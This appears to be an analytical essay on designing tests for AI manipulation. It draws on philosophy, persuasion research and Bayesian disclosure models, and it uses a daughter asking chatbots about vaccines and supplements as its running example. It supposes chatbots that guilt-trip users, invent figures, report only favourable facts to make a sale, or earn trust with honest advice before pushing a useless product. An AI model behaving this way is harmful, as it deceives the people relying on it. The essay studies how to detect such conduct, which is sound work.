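| 12 | 11 | People give way to almost any challenge, perhaps because they side with the last speaker |
| 3 | 10 | Something other than evidence makes the weak version persuasive, such as a vivid story |

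The result is hardest to interpret when belief drops only slightly after both the strong and the weak counterargument. A daughter who has since read five other good trials has little reason to change her mind about the vaccine, so researchers should ask what participants have read or heard since the conversation. They should also check the transcripts. If the chatbot told her that doctors who question the vaccine are dishonest, it may have made her belief more resistant by making her less responsive to reasons, so that she dismisses a strong counterargument as readily as a weak one.

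How people defend a belief also affects what can be learned from their ratings. *Resistance strategies and attitude certainty in persuasion* compares counterarguing (looking for flaws in the opposing case) with bolstering (thinking of support for one's own view). In two experiments, people who saw their thoughts as counterarguments were less certain of their attitude, and less willing to act on it, when the opposing case seemed weak than when it seemed strong. Among people who saw themselves as bolstering, certainty depended less on the quality of the opposing case. A small counterargument gap could therefore come from people who are thinking hard about their own side. Asking people how certain they are, as well as what they believe, might reveal differences that belief ratings miss.

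Even a large gap shows only how the belief responds now, not how it was formed. A chatbot could guilt-trip the daughter in March, and she could still weigh a counterargument sensibly in April. If most of the chatbot's influence has faded by then, her response will mainly reflect opinions she held before they talked. Researchers therefore need a comparison group that originally read the same evidence on a plain page. If both groups hold the belief about equally strongly before the challenge, but the gap is 10 points for the readers and 3 for those who talked to the chatbot, the conversation has probably made people less sensitive to counterevidence. To find out how the chatbot persuaded them, researchers would still have to vary the strength of its original arguments.

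### People who drop out and people who forget

Some participants don't complete the follow-up, and they may differ from those who do. In the first 2024 experiment, 14% didn't complete it. The researchers recalculated the result as if all of them had gone back to their original belief, and still found a reduction of 12.7 points. This assumption is cautious but not the worst case, since some of the missing people might have come to believe their theory more strongly than before. When the beliefs of 14% of a group are unknown on a 100-point scale, the group's true average could lie anywhere within a 14-point range.

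In the delayed test, dropouts during the month do little to distort the comparison between strong and weak counterarguments if the computer assigns the counterarguments only after people return, though the result then applies to the kind of people who come back. Dropouts are a more serious problem for the comparison between the chatbot and the plain page, because people may leave those groups for different reasons. If a guilt trip annoyed some people so much that they ignored the second invitation, those who returned would mostly be people it had worked on. Similar dropout rates in the two groups would be reassuring but wouldn't rule this out.

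The study would also have to be large. With a standard deviation of 20 points and 500 people reading each counterargument in each group, the confidence interval for the difference between the two gaps would be about ±3.5 points. That requires 2,000 people to return, so if 14% drop out, the study must start with about 2,330, plus those who read nothing new.

Forgetting causes a different problem. *Attitudes* (Tormala and Rucker, 2025) notes that people often keep an opinion after forgetting the details behind it. The daughter may remember that the vaccine seemed worthwhile but not that a trial persuaded her. If the strong counterargument exposes a flaw in that trial, she may not realise that it undermines her view. She would then look unresponsive to reasons, even though she reasoned well when she formed the view.

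People can also forget where a claim came from. Pratkanis, Greenwald and colleagues describe the *relative sleeper effect*, in which a message from a highly credible source loses some of its influence over time. The same message from a less credible source persuades less at first, but its influence fades less or not at all. One explanation is that people gradually stop connecting the message with its source. A listener who discounted a claim in March because it came from a chatbot might give it more weight in April, after forgetting where it came from. Her belief would seem durable only because she had forgotten a good reason to doubt it.

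Researchers could test for both kinds of forgetting by reminding a random half of the participants, just before the counterargument, what they were told and that a chatbot told them. Suppose the gap is 3 points without the reminder and 10 with it. The participants can evidently still weigh the reasons once they remember them, so forgetting explains the small gap better than lasting damage to their judgement does.

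## If ordinary reasoning runs on shortcuts, what is there to bypass?

The tests so far try to separate people who weigh reasons from people who react to something else, such as a confident tone or a source's reputation. But people need to react to such things to get through an ordinary day. A patient takes the tablets her doctor prescribes, a tourist picks the restaurant with a queue outside, and almost nobody who believes the Earth is four and a half billion years old has checked the measurements. McKenna points out that people have much of their knowledge only because they depend on others. If forming a belief by a shortcut always bypasses reason, doctors, teachers and weather forecasters routinely bypass people's reason.

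Klenk, who takes bypassing to mean skipping conscious deliberation, argues that a test for missing deliberation would produce false positives. It would flag testimony, which people often accept at face value because they consider the source credible, even though testimony is unlikely to be a form of manipulation. It would also flag the use of mental shortcuts, or *heuristics*, such as the recognition heuristic.

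The recognition heuristic is a rule for guessing which of two things is larger, richer or more successful. Someone who has heard of only one of them picks that one. Goldstein and Gigerenzer (2002), in *Models of Ecological Rationality*, asked about a dozen Americans and Germans whether San Diego or San Antonio has more people. About two-thirds of the Americans correctly chose San Diego. All the Germans did too, and about half of them had never heard of San Antonio.

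Goldstein and Gigerenzer use three imaginary sisters to explain how knowing less can help. Each sister takes a test that names two of the 100 largest German cities at a time and asks which is bigger. The youngest has heard of none of them, so she guesses and scores 50%. The eldest has heard of all 100 and knows enough to score 60%. The middle sister has heard of 50. When she recognises only one city in a pair, it is the larger one 80% of the time. When she recognises both, she does as well as the eldest, and when she recognises neither, she guesses. She recognises exactly one city in 50.5% of the pairs, both in 24.7% and neither in 24.7%, so her score is

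0.505 × 80% + 0.247 × 60% + 0.247 × 50% ≈ 68%.

She beats her studious sister because she can use a shortcut that her sister can't.

The psychologist Arie Kruglanski doubts that shortcuts and arguments work differently. In the elaboration likelihood model, a source's expertise is a cue that sways people who aren't examining the arguments. Kruglanski and Thompson (1999), in *Persuasion by a Single Route*, propose instead that cues and arguments are both evidence from which people draw conclusions. Slides from Kruglanski's later talk, *Appreciation and Override Processes in Attitude Change* (2020), present an argument for buying a product as a syllogism: products with a high ratio of quality to price are worth buying, this product has one, so it is worth buying. Relying on a cue can take the same form. Vaccines that most doctors recommend are usually worth having, most doctors recommend this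 one, so it is probably worth having.

If Kruglanski is right, there is no separate faculty of reason for an AI to bypass. Even a daughter who studies a vaccine trial line by line trusts the researchers to have counted the cases honestly. A chatbot that appealed to her trust in doctors would do much the same thing as one that showed her the trial.

### One remark, three versions

Defenders of a bypassing test have several replies, and one example helps compare them. The daughter asks a chatbot about the shingles vaccine, and it says that four in five doctors recommend the vaccine for people her father's age. In the *true* version, a proper survey found this. In the *invented* version, the chatbot made the figure up. In the *irrelevant* version, the figure is true, but she had asked whether her father should have the injection this week or after he finishes a course of steroids, and the survey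 didn't cover timing.

Suppose that in all three versions she accepts the remark as support for the injection within a second or two. On the deliberation reading, the chatbot has bypassed her reason every time, including in the version where it gave her useful information.

### Responding to reasons without deliberating

The obvious reply is to stop requiring deliberation and ask whether her belief responds to reasons. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed this idea in their 1998 book *Responsibility and Control* to explain when people are morally responsible for their actions. They hold fixed the process that actually produced an action and ask what the person would have done if there had been good reason to act differently. They distinguish *receptivity*, the capacity to recognise reasons, from *reactivity*, the capacity to act on them. On their account, a responsible person must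 recognise reasons in an intelligible pattern, but need only be able to act on some of them.

The sensitivity reading of bypassing applies a similar idea to beliefs, but writers can easily slip back into talking about deliberation. *Neonatology in Austria*, a paper on the ethics of newborn care, cites Fischer and Ravizza for the view that freedom is the capacity to react to reasons, but then asks whether nudges bypass the capacity to deliberate. These capacities are different, because people can react to a good reason without deliberating about it.

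Trust in testimony often passes the revised test. A patient who normally takes her doctor's word may stop doing so if he smells of whisky or she learns that he owns shares in the drug company. McKenna cites research on this *epistemic vigilance*, which suggests people are primed to look for signs that a speaker is untrustworthy or doesn't have their interests at heart.

Recognition is a harder case, because people who rely on it can seem to ignore everything else. Goldstein and Gigerenzer taught 21 Chicago students that German cities with a major-league football team are usually larger than cities without one. The students then judged which of two cities was larger, one they knew and had just learned had no team, or one they had never heard of. They chose the familiar city in 273 of 296 comparisons. But the football information gave the unfamiliar city only about a 56% chance of being larger,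 whereas recognition is right about 80% of the time when Chicago students judge German cities. Sticking with the familiar city was reasonable, though the students should have become slightly less confident. Researchers testing an AI should ask people for ratings rather than choices, since a choice may not change even when someone has taken a weak reason into account.

In the true version of the chatbot's remark, the daughter might move 10 points on hearing that four in five doctors recommend the vaccine and 2 points on hearing that only half do, so her belief would depend on the strength of the consensus. She would show the same 8-point gap in the invented version, as she would with an invented trial. She might even show it in the irrelevant version, when deciding whether to have the injection this week, although neither figure has any bearing on timing. The gap would look like good reasoning,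 but responding to the strength of a cue is responding to reasons only if the cue bears on the question, and we can't tell from the gap whether it does.

### Valid and misleading cues

Klenk himself notes that it is rational to rely on recognition where recognition correlates with what one is trying to judge. Goldstein and Gigerenzer measure this as

recognition validity = *R* / (*R* + *W*),

where *R* is the number of pairs in which the heuristic gives the right answer and *W* the number in which it gives the wrong one. They compare this to what the psychologist Egon Brunswik called *ecological validity*, meaning roughly how well a cue indicates the truth in a given environment. This suggests another reply to the objection: an AI bypasses reason when it triggers a shortcut in a situation where the cue is misleading.

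People do adjust to a cue's validity to some extent. *The recognition heuristic* (Gigerenzer and Goldstein, 2011), a review of a decade of research, describes a study by Pohl on Swiss cities. Recognition was a good guide to which of two cities had more people (86% validity) but useless for judging their distance from the centre of Switzerland (51%). People's answers followed recognition 89% of the time for population and 54% for distance. Doctors' recommendations are similarly a good guide to whether someone should have a vaccine, but the survey doesn't cover when to have it. If the Swiss result carries over, many people would notice this difference on their own, and a chatbot that led them to overlook it would have interfered with their judgement.

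People seem worse at noticing that someone has selected the cases. Recognition is a good guide to the heights of large mountains, but Pohl also gave people pairs for which it was right only about half the time, and they still relied on it heavily. An AI could exploit this without lying. Suppose most doctors recommend 62 out of 100 treatments, and 54 of those 62 work, so their recommendation has a validity of 87%. A chatbot whose owner sells the 8 that don't work could mention doctors' opinions only when promoting those. Everything it said about doctors would be true, and its listeners would be using a cue that is usually right, but it would mislead them every time. Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, similarly argues that many heuristics are good rules to reason with, but that a designer can exploit people's reliance on them.

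An influencer can also create a cue. Goldstein and Gigerenzer repeatedly showed 16 residents of Munich the names of American cities, many of them unfamiliar. In the first week, participants judged an unfamiliar city to be larger than a familiar one in 9.6% of comparisons. By the fourth week, when the study had made the new names familiar, this had risen to 17.2%. Accuracy on the repeated questions had fallen from 74.8% to 71.3%, a drop that was only just statistically significant. A chatbot that kept mentioning a brand might make it seem established in the same way.

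In the invented version, the daughter's only cue was the chatbot's report of the doctors' opinions. If the chatbot often makes figures up, she relied on a poor cue, even if she had no chance to find that out.

### Can a nudge be a reason?

The philosopher Neil Levy denies that most nudges bypass reasoning. In *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink* (2019), he discusses the small advantage that candidates gain from being listed first on a ballot, even when the order is alphabetical or drawn by lot. Levy thinks voters probably take this seemingly irrelevant order as an implicit recommendation. Following recommendations is usually sensible, so on his view ballot order influences voters through a reasoning process, which goes wrong here because nobody was recommending anyone.

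Levy interprets an experiment on lung specialists in a similar way. When researchers described a patient and asked whether to order a CT scan, 54% of the doctors ordered one. When the researchers said that a scan had already been ordered, 71% let it go ahead. The researchers called this a bias, arguing that only the clinical information should count. Levy answers that a qualified colleague's decision is also evidence.

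On this account, the chatbot addresses the daughter's reasoning in all three versions, giving her a good reason in the true version and a bad reason in the other two. Levy says that harmful nudges undermine autonomy the same way lies do, by giving people bad reasons.

Levy counts a process as reasoning if its function is to respond appropriately to reasons, even if it sometimes fails. This answers the charge that every shortcut is irrational, but most of the processes by which people form beliefs probably meet that condition, so few would count as bypassing reasoning. Levy allows for a few possible exceptions, such as priming. However, someone testing an AI needs to know how well a process worked on a particular occasion, as well as what its function is.

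Researchers could test Levy's explanation. If people accept a default because they see it as a recommendation, they should be less inclined to accept it after learning that a computer chose it at random. Ordinary disclosure is a weaker test, because someone who learns that officials chose a default for her own good still has a recommendation. De Ridder, Kroese and van Gestel (2021) reviewed the evidence in *Nudgeability* and concluded that the effects of nudges don't depend on whether they are transparent or on how people are thinking at the time, although people can't be nudged into something they don't want. The finding about transparency fits Levy's account, but it would also fit people accepting defaults out of mere laziness.

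Levy also defends what he calls *nudges to reason*, which make people more responsive to genuine evidence. In *Nudges in a post-truth world*, he considers choosing a source or news channel that won't provoke people into resisting the evidence more strongly. Critics may object that evidence has the same weight whoever reports it, so choosing the messenger exploits something non-rational. In *Nudges to reason*, Levy (2017) replies to one critic, Geoff Keeling, that such nudges threaten autonomy at most in certain circumstances.

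Varying argument strength could help identify those circumstances. Suppose an unpopular messenger moves people 4 points with strong arguments and 3 with weak ones. If a trusted messenger moves them 12 points with strong arguments and 4 with weak ones, the change of messenger has made them more responsive to argument quality. If the figures are 12 and 11, the change has made strong and weak arguments more persuasive by the same amount.

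Checking that people end up with true beliefs would not be enough. Grundmann's *The Possibility of Epistemic Nudging* describes how triggering automatic processes, sometimes even biases, could nudge someone who doesn't respond to evidence into a true belief. The same technique might have led that person to a false belief just as easily.

### Reasoning well with limited time

Careful thinking takes time, so it isn't always worth doing. Psychologists such as Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths build *resource-rational* models, which define good reasoning as the best use of limited time, memory and attention. On this view, a shortcut is rational if a more careful method wouldn't improve the person's judgement enough to justify the effort.

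Suppose the daughter would be right about the vaccine 80% of the time by following doctors, and 85% of the time if she also spent an evening reading about trials. The evening is worthwhile only if

0.05 × value of being right > cost of the evening.

If being right is worth £1,000 to her, the extra accuracy is worth only £50. That is less than the £80 the evening of reading costs her, so she should follow the doctors. If her father has reacted badly to vaccines before, being right might be worth £5,000. The extra accuracy would then be worth £250, so she should do the reading.

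Goldstein and Gigerenzer would object to treating every heuristic as a compromise of this kind. In their example, the middle sister's shortcut saves effort and also makes her more accurate than the eldest. But on either approach, a lack of deliberation isn't a fault in itself.

The daughter reasons well in the true version, and probably in the invented one too, if checking the figure would take more effort than it was worth. So we can't use resource-rationality to tell an honest chatbot from a lying one. She reasons less well in the irrelevant version, because a moment's thought would be enough to notice that the survey didn't cover timing. She would have more of an excuse if the chatbot had buried the figure in a 300-word reply.

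An AI can also make careful thinking harder. The false claim about the clinic's last appointments, for example, would leave her no evening for reading, so following the doctors might be the best she could do. She would have used her time well, but the AI would have caused the shortage. Researchers should therefore judge her reasoning against the time and attention she would have had without the AI's interference. They could test for this by removing the deadline and checking whether she still relies on the shortcut. Gigerenzer (2015), in *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism*, makes a similar point about public policy. He objects to justifying nudges by people's supposed irrationality, because this blames individual minds and ignores the institutions that steer people to exploit them.

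### From bypassing to mistakes

On Noggle's later account, manipulating someone means trying to induce a mistake, so it doesn't matter whether she deliberated, used a heuristic or did both.

This separates the three versions well. In the true version, the daughter makes no mistake. In the invented one, she comes to believe something false about doctors, even if she reasons from it faultlessly. In the irrelevant one, everything she believes about doctors is true, but she mistakenly treats it as evidence about timing.

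Honest speakers induce mistakes too. A chatbot might repeat a survey that was accurate when it was published but is now out of date, as any doctor might. Noggle excludes such cases by requiring an intention to induce the mistake, which a chatbot may not have. Klenk adds that people can also use an AI manipulatively without meaning to trick anybody. In one of his examples, a company lets software compare versions of a website and adopt whichever works best, which may turn out to be a deceptive design. A test without the intention requirement would count innocent errors as manipulation, but experiments on listeners would not be enough to apply a test that includes it.

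Researchers would also still need to know what counts as a mistake. When people rely on doctors' opinions, that again depends on how valid the cue is.

### Who decides which cues are valid?

The objection defeats any test that treats the use of a shortcut as bypassing. It leaves room for one that asks whether listeners rely on a cue less when it is uninformative and they are in a position to notice:

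cue-responsiveness = Δ(informative cue) − Δ(uninformative cue).

Suppose people who read the survey result on a plain page move 10 points on whether to have the vaccine and 3 on when to have it. The chatbot's listeners move 10 and 9 points. The gap is 7 points for the readers and 1 for the listeners, so something about the conversation has probably made people less discriminating. The comparison with the plain page is essential because the two questions may differ in other ways, such as how firmly people already hold their views. The result is a matter of degree, and it applies only to this cue, these questions and this kind of listener. The same chatbot might leave people's judgement of expert opinion intact while making them overrate popularity.

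Someone has to decide which cues are informative, and listeners' reactions can't decide this, because the test is supposed to assess those reactions. Past records can help. Researchers could count how often treatments that most doctors recommended turned out to work, but they would first have to choose which treatments and patients to include. Goldstein's review stresses that nobody can estimate the validity of recognition without such a *reference class*. The father belongs to the classes of all patients, people over seventy, and people over seventy who take steroids, and doctors' recommendations may have a better record for some of these classes than for others.

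The researchers would also have to decide how valid a cue must be before an AI may rely on it. A cue that is right 60% of the time might be good enough for choosing a film but not for a medical decision. They would need to decide how much a listener ought to notice, since a pharmacist has less excuse than the daughter for overlooking a gap in the survey. Political questions raise a further problem, because whether agreement among economists is a good guide to a policy depends partly on what people want the policy to achieve.

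These decisions make the test partly normative. How often a cue has pointed to the truth is a factual question, at least once someone has chosen the reference class. But in practice, whoever designs the test, whether a developer, a regulator or an academic, also decides how much care people should take and how much a speaker should do to protect them from error.

Klenk warns that the choice of definition matters in practice, because engineers will build different systems to satisfy different definitions. For instance, a developer that counts customer ratings as a valid cue allows its own chatbot to rely on them. It would be better for people with no stake in the product to set the standard before seeing any results. For medical cues, they might include doctors and patients. If they also published the standard and the data, anyone who disagreed about a cue could rescore the chatbot.

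## Can an AI manipulate someone who is reasoning well?

Ordinary trust in doctors shows that a bypassing test can flag too much. It may also flag too little, because some manipulators give people good reasons and let them think. In *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, Gorin (2014) argues that manipulation need not bypass or damage anyone's reason. If he is right, a chatbot could pass every test described so far and still manipulate people.

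### Manipulating people with good reasons

Gorin begins with a politician who privately doubts that God exists but quotes Scripture to win over religious voters. They infer that he is like them and vote for him. He needs them to draw that inference, so he hasn't bypassed their reasoning.

A defender of the bypassing account might reply that manipulators can also interfere with reason, as officials do when they frighten the public before proposing a security law. But the next manipulator leaves his target's mind as he found it. A doctor wants a ninety-year-old patient to give up a treatment that he has already decided not to provide. He could tell her that 90% of patients survive it. He tells her instead that 10% do not, and she turns it down. He has only exploited a weakness that she already had. (A delivery experiment would catch him.)

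In a third case, James will inherit money from his cousin Jacques, who believes that without God his life would be meaningless and he would have no reason to go on. James gives Jacques the strongest arguments for atheism, intending to cause his suicide, and Jacques kills himself. Jacques reasons consistently from his own beliefs, though one could object that those beliefs are mistaken and that James exploits the mistake.

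Gorin therefore adds two cases with no such mistake. In one, a person plans to tell you an outrageous lie in two months and first earns your trust with sensible advice and sound arguments. She then has to leave the country and never tells the lie. In the other, a presidential candidate cares only about global warming, but she campaigns on whatever other policies are popular and argues for them well. After winning, she pursues climate policies that most of her voters oppose. Gorin thinks she manipulated the people who voted for the popular policies, even if those policies were also the right ones.

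Gorin draws on Claudia Mills, who wrote that a manipulator is interested in reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers". Mills concluded that manipulators pass off bad reasons as good ones, but Gorin points out that a good reason is sometimes more effective at influencing someone.

It is debatable whether the adviser who never told her planned lie manipulated her friend. Perhaps she only prepared to wrong her friend, just as someone who buys a ladder for a burglary hasn't yet committed one. But a friend who later read about the plan in the adviser's journal could reasonably feel manipulated. Either way, such plans are hard to test for. Suppose a chatbot gave accurate health advice for months so that its users would believe it when it recommended a useless product. Any experiment run during those months would fail to distinguish it from an honest chatbot.

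Klenk objects that the bypassing criterion also misses peer pressure and charm. A teenager who starts smoking to keep his friends may have deliberated all night and judged correctly what he would lose by refusing. This example is mostly a problem for the deliberation reading. Researchers could still detect a chatbot that relied on charm by varying the strength of its arguments, but a test that measures only beliefs would miss pressure that changes only what people do.

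### True statements and suppressed evidence

*Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* (Breakey, 2023) describes a more ordinary case. Anna is discussing the ethics of abortion with Bob. She knows some true facts about fetal development that would make him wary of her strongly pro-choice position. She thinks they would mislead him, so she leaves them out and argues from other points that are accurate and relevant.

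Breakey calls this *rational manipulation* and defines it by five conditions:

- The persuader aims to convince someone of a claim.
- She believes that the claim is true and justified.
- She knows of true evidence that the listener might count against it.
- She deliberately withholds that evidence because it might mislead him.
- He has no compelling reason to expect her to do so.

Breakey thinks Anna is wrong to withhold evidence from Bob, for three reasons. Bob has not consented to a discussion on these terms, Anna has overridden his ability to weigh the evidence, and he has less control over any choices he bases on his new belief. The technique also fails what Breakey calls a "sunlight test" because it works only if the listener doesn't understand what is happening. Persuaders are more convincing when they seem to be giving the whole case. Bob cannot protect himself by pausing to think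 more carefully, because the missing evidence will distort his careful thinking too.

The fifth condition excludes many cases. Customers know that a salesperson will present one side, and jurors know that they won't see all the evidence. Breakey also allows speakers with limited time to concentrate on their strongest points, though he thinks this excuse weakens as a discussion goes on. The excuse is weak for a chatbot, which can write 300 words in a second.

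Users' expectations of chatbots are less clear. Someone who opens a political party's chatbot should expect advocacy, while someone who asks a general assistant about a product probably expects a full answer, even if the developer has set the assistant up to favour that product. Such an assistant may not meet the second condition, since it may have no view about the product. But Breakey doesn't claim that arguments outside his definition are morally acceptable.

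### Six facts out of twenty

Suppose the daughter who asked about the vaccine now asks a chatbot whether a supplement would ease her father's arthritis. Twenty independent facts bear on the question, ten on each side. Each favourable fact has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and each unfavourable one a ratio of 1/1.5. She starts at 50%, which is odds of 1. The whole record would leave her there, because the ratios cancel out:

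1.5¹⁰ × (1/1.5)¹⁰ = 1.

The chatbot truthfully reports six of the favourable facts and stops. If she takes them as a fair sample of the evidence, her odds rise to 1.5⁶, or about 11.4 to 1, a probability of about 92%.

A fact-checker would approve all six statements. Her reasoning is also sound, since Bayes' rule gives 92% for six independent facts of this strength. Weaker facts, with likelihood ratios of 1.1, would have left her at 64%, so a comparison of strong and weak arguments would show a 28-point gap, as expected of someone who responds to the strength of arguments. Yet the chatbot has moved her 42 points on a question where the evidence is evenly balanced, by choosing which facts to show her. Such selection may help to explain why GPT-4o could still promote conspiracy theories when researchers required it to be truthful.

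Her only mistake was assuming that the sample was fair. Six facts drawn at random from this record would all be favourable about once in 185 draws. But she can't see the other fourteen facts, so she can't tell how unusual the chatbot's selection was.

### What a suspicious listener should conclude

She could treat the chatbot's silence as evidence. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, studied decision-makers who depend on people with a stake in the outcome for verifiable information. They found that a sophisticated decision-maker who knows which facts matter and what the other party wants may be able to get all the relevant information from that party alone.

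In the supplement example, suppose the daughter knows that there are twenty facts, that the chatbot has all of them, and that it is trying to make a sale. She assumes that anything it leaves out is unfavourable. When it reports six facts, she counts the other fourteen against the supplement, and her odds fall to 1.5⁶ × (1/1.5)¹⁴, a probability of about 4%. The chatbot would do better to report all ten favourable facts. She would then count the other ten against the supplement and reach the correct probability, 50%, despite hearing only favourable facts.

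But this inference requires her to know a lot about the chatbot. If it only has room to report six facts, leaving out the rest isn't a bad sign. Ratios of 1.5 and 1/1.5 mean that each fact has a 60% chance of being favourable if the supplement works and a 40% chance if it doesn't. A record of twenty facts will therefore include at least six favourable ones 99.8% of the time if the supplement works, and 87.4% of the time if it doesn't. If the chatbot reports six favourable facts whenever it can, hearing six has a likelihood ratio of only 0.998/0.874, or about 1.14.

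| What the daughter assumes about the chatbot | Where the six facts should take her |
|---|---|
| It reported a fair sample | 92% |
| It chose six favourable facts and had no room for more | 53% |
| It reported every favourable fact it had | 4% |

All three answers are good reasoning from different assumptions, and people who use a real chatbot rarely know which assumption is true.

People also tend to be less suspicious than they should be. In *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015), pairs of people played a game. The sender saw a whole number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it or stay silent, but could not lie. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when the guess was high.

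A sender with a 5 should reveal it. Silence then means 4 at most, so a sender with a 4 should reveal it too, and so on down until silence can only mean 1. In practice, senders revealed the highest numbers but withheld some of the middle ones, and they benefited because receivers guessed too high when they heard nothing. Receivers improved when they learned the true number immediately after each of many guesses, but much more slowly when feedback was less direct. Someone who asks a chatbot about arthritis or politics rarely gets such quick, direct feedback.

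A second chatbot would not necessarily help. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition between interested parties is generally not enough to protect an unsophisticated or poorly informed decision-maker, though it can be if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Chatbots deployed by two rival supplement makers, for example, might both omit the evidence that no supplement helps.

A chatbot may also do its research out of the user's sight. *Covert Learning and Disclosure* (Escudé, 2026) models a sender who investigates in secret and has only a limited ability to misreport the results. In equilibrium, the receiver is as sceptical as possible of the sender's claims and learns everything the sender discovered. The receiver still doesn't learn about anything the sender chose not to investigate.

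### Persuading a fully rational judge

A persuader can gain from choosing what to look for even if he has to report everything he finds. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows this with a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants the correct verdict, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 50%. They both initially put that probability at 30%. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, such as which forensic tests to run, and the law requires him to report the full outcome.

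The judge would always acquit if there were no investigation, and would convict 30% of the time if the investigation settled every case. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and points to guilt with probability 3/7 when the defendant is innocent. Out of 100 defendants, it incriminates all 30 guilty ones and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. An incriminated defendant therefore has a 50% chance of being guilty, and the judge convicts, assuming she sides with the prosecutor when the two verdicts are equally good. She convicts 60 defendants even though she knows that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

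The judge gains nothing from the investigation. If she acquitted everyone, she would be right in 70 cases out of 100. After the investigation, she is right about the 40 people she acquits and 30 of the 60 she convicts, which again makes 70.

Her average belief hasn't changed either. She is at 50% in 60 cases and at 0% in the other 40, an average of 30%. Bayes' rule guarantees this, so the prosecutor can't make a rational judge more confident of guilt on average. He gains because she convicts at 50% as readily as at 100%. The standard persuasion experiment compares average ratings, so it could find no effect from an AI that had changed what most people did, and researchers should therefore record decisions as well as beliefs.

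The prosecutor probably does not manipulate the judge. She understands his strategy and it still works, so the strategy passes the sunlight test. A chatbot would be like the prosecutor if it let the user see how it had chosen its searches and then reported every result. A chatbot that reads all twenty facts and then picks six is more like Anna.

Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, used this theory to measure how well one language model could persuade another. One model tried to shift the other's position on a debate topic, measured on a seven-point scale from strong opposition to strong support. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, moved a small Llama model by an average of 0.23 points in one round and 1.27 points over three. Cheng and You also trained an even smaller model to persuade, which raised the average shift it produced over three rounds from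 0.21 to 0.38 points.

These figures are not good evidence of persuasion that would work on a rational listener. A receiver whose position tracks its belief, and that correctly allows for how the sender chooses arguments, should not move towards the sender on average. The gain of 1.27 points suggests that the receiving model took one-sided arguments largely at face value, as the daughter did when she reached 92%. The study did not test persuasion on people, but 45 participants judged whether the receiver's changes of position were reasonable.

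### Deception, selection and the limits of a pass

Defenders of the bypassing account could call the supplement chatbot deceptive rather than manipulative. *Paltering* means misleading someone with true statements, and the chatbot does this by giving the daughter a false impression of the evidence. This reply preserves the definition, but it doesn't help users much if a rule against manipulation permits paltering. It also fits some cases poorly, since Bob's new belief may be true and Anna may have deceived him only about how complete her case was. *An Elusive Concept* (2025), a chapter from a book on manipulation, argues that rational persuasion, deception and coercion can't explain manipulation even in combination, so reclassifying cases among them may not settle much.

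A more useful response is to test how the AI chooses its evidence. By Klenk's indifference criterion, for instance, a recommender system is manipulative if it selects content because the content holds people's attention rather than because it gives them reasons. Researchers could supply a chatbot with all twenty facts and calculate

selection = share of favourable facts reported − share of unfavourable facts reported.

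The supplement chatbot scores 6/10 − 0/10 = 0.6, while one that reported three facts from each side would score 0. The measure also works when the evidence is lopsided, because a chatbot that reported all of 18 favourable and 2 unfavourable facts would still score 0. Researchers could test whether the sales goal caused the skew by instructing another copy to discourage customers and checking whether its choice of facts reversed.

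This would not catch the adviser who tells the truth for two months to prepare for a lie. Researchers therefore also have to accept that a pass doesn't rule out manipulation. A pass is still useful because it shows that listeners responded to the reasons they received.

### Showing people what the AI left out

Breakey observes that a belief formed by rational manipulation is vulnerable if the suppressed evidence turns up later. Researchers could use this in an *omitted-facts test*. They would give a chatbot a fixed set of facts, let it persuade people and record their beliefs. They would then show people the facts it had left out and ask again:

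reversal = belief after the conversation − belief after the omitted facts.

The remaining fourteen facts, four favourable and all ten unfavourable, would bring the daughter from 92% back to 50%, a reversal of 42 points. Another group should read all twenty facts on a plain page, to show where people end up when nobody has selected the evidence. The results in the table are invented and assume that this group ends at 50%.

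| What people receive first | Belief afterwards | Belief after the omitted facts | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three facts from each side | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Six favourable facts, taken as a fair sample | 92% | 50% | 42 |
| Six favourable facts, with a lasting first impression | 92% | 65% | 27 |
| Six favourable facts, heard with suspicion | 53% | 50% | 3 |

A small reversal is not always reassuring. In the third row, people are still 15 points above those who read the whole record, so the selection had an effect that later disclosure didn't undo. In the last row, the listeners protected themselves, but the chatbot was just as selective as before. Researchers should therefore report the selection score alongside the reversal.

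They would also have to decide how to introduce the omitted facts. "Here is some further information" is fairly neutral, but "the chatbot had this information and did not mention it" gives people a reason to distrust everything it told them. Randomly assigning people to one of the two introductions would show how much of the reversal comes from distrust. Some people may give extra weight to whatever they read last, so another group should read the fourteen facts first and the chatbot's six second.

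Anna would object that the facts she left out were misleading. A true fact can pull people away from the right answer, so a large reversal shows that a belief depended on the omission, but not that the belief was false. Researchers could test her objection by letting the chatbot respond to the omitted facts in front of half the participants. If it then persuades people that those facts matter less than they seem, it could have mentioned and explained them from the start. If it can't, the original conversation persuaded people only because the chatbot left those facts out.

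## What can be tested when listeners cannot check the AI's arguments?

Showing people the facts an AI left out helps only if they can judge how much those facts matter. Comparing the effects of strong and weak arguments relies on the same ability. If a chatbot explains a drug interaction with a page of pharmacology, the daughter may find a sound explanation and a flawed one equally convincing. She would then change her mind by the same amount in both cases, as she would if the chatbot had flattered her into agreeing.

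Suppose a group of listeners accepts 90% of sound arguments and 85% of flawed ones. Acceptance then has a likelihood ratio of 0.90/0.85, or about 1.06, so it is very weak evidence that an argument is sound. If half of all the arguments were sound, about 51% of the accepted ones would be.

### Separating judgement from trust

The 5-point gap between 90% and 85% is a poor measure of these listeners' ability, because it also depends on how readily they accept anything. Psychologists separate the two with *signal detection theory*. The theory assumes that every argument gives the listener some impression of soundness, and that she accepts it if the impression is strong enough. Sound arguments make a stronger impression on average, but the impressions vary along a bell curve for both kinds, and the curves overlap. The measure *d-prime* (written d′) is the distance between the centres of the two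 curves, in standard deviations:

d′ = *z*(share of sound arguments accepted) − *z*(share of flawed arguments accepted).

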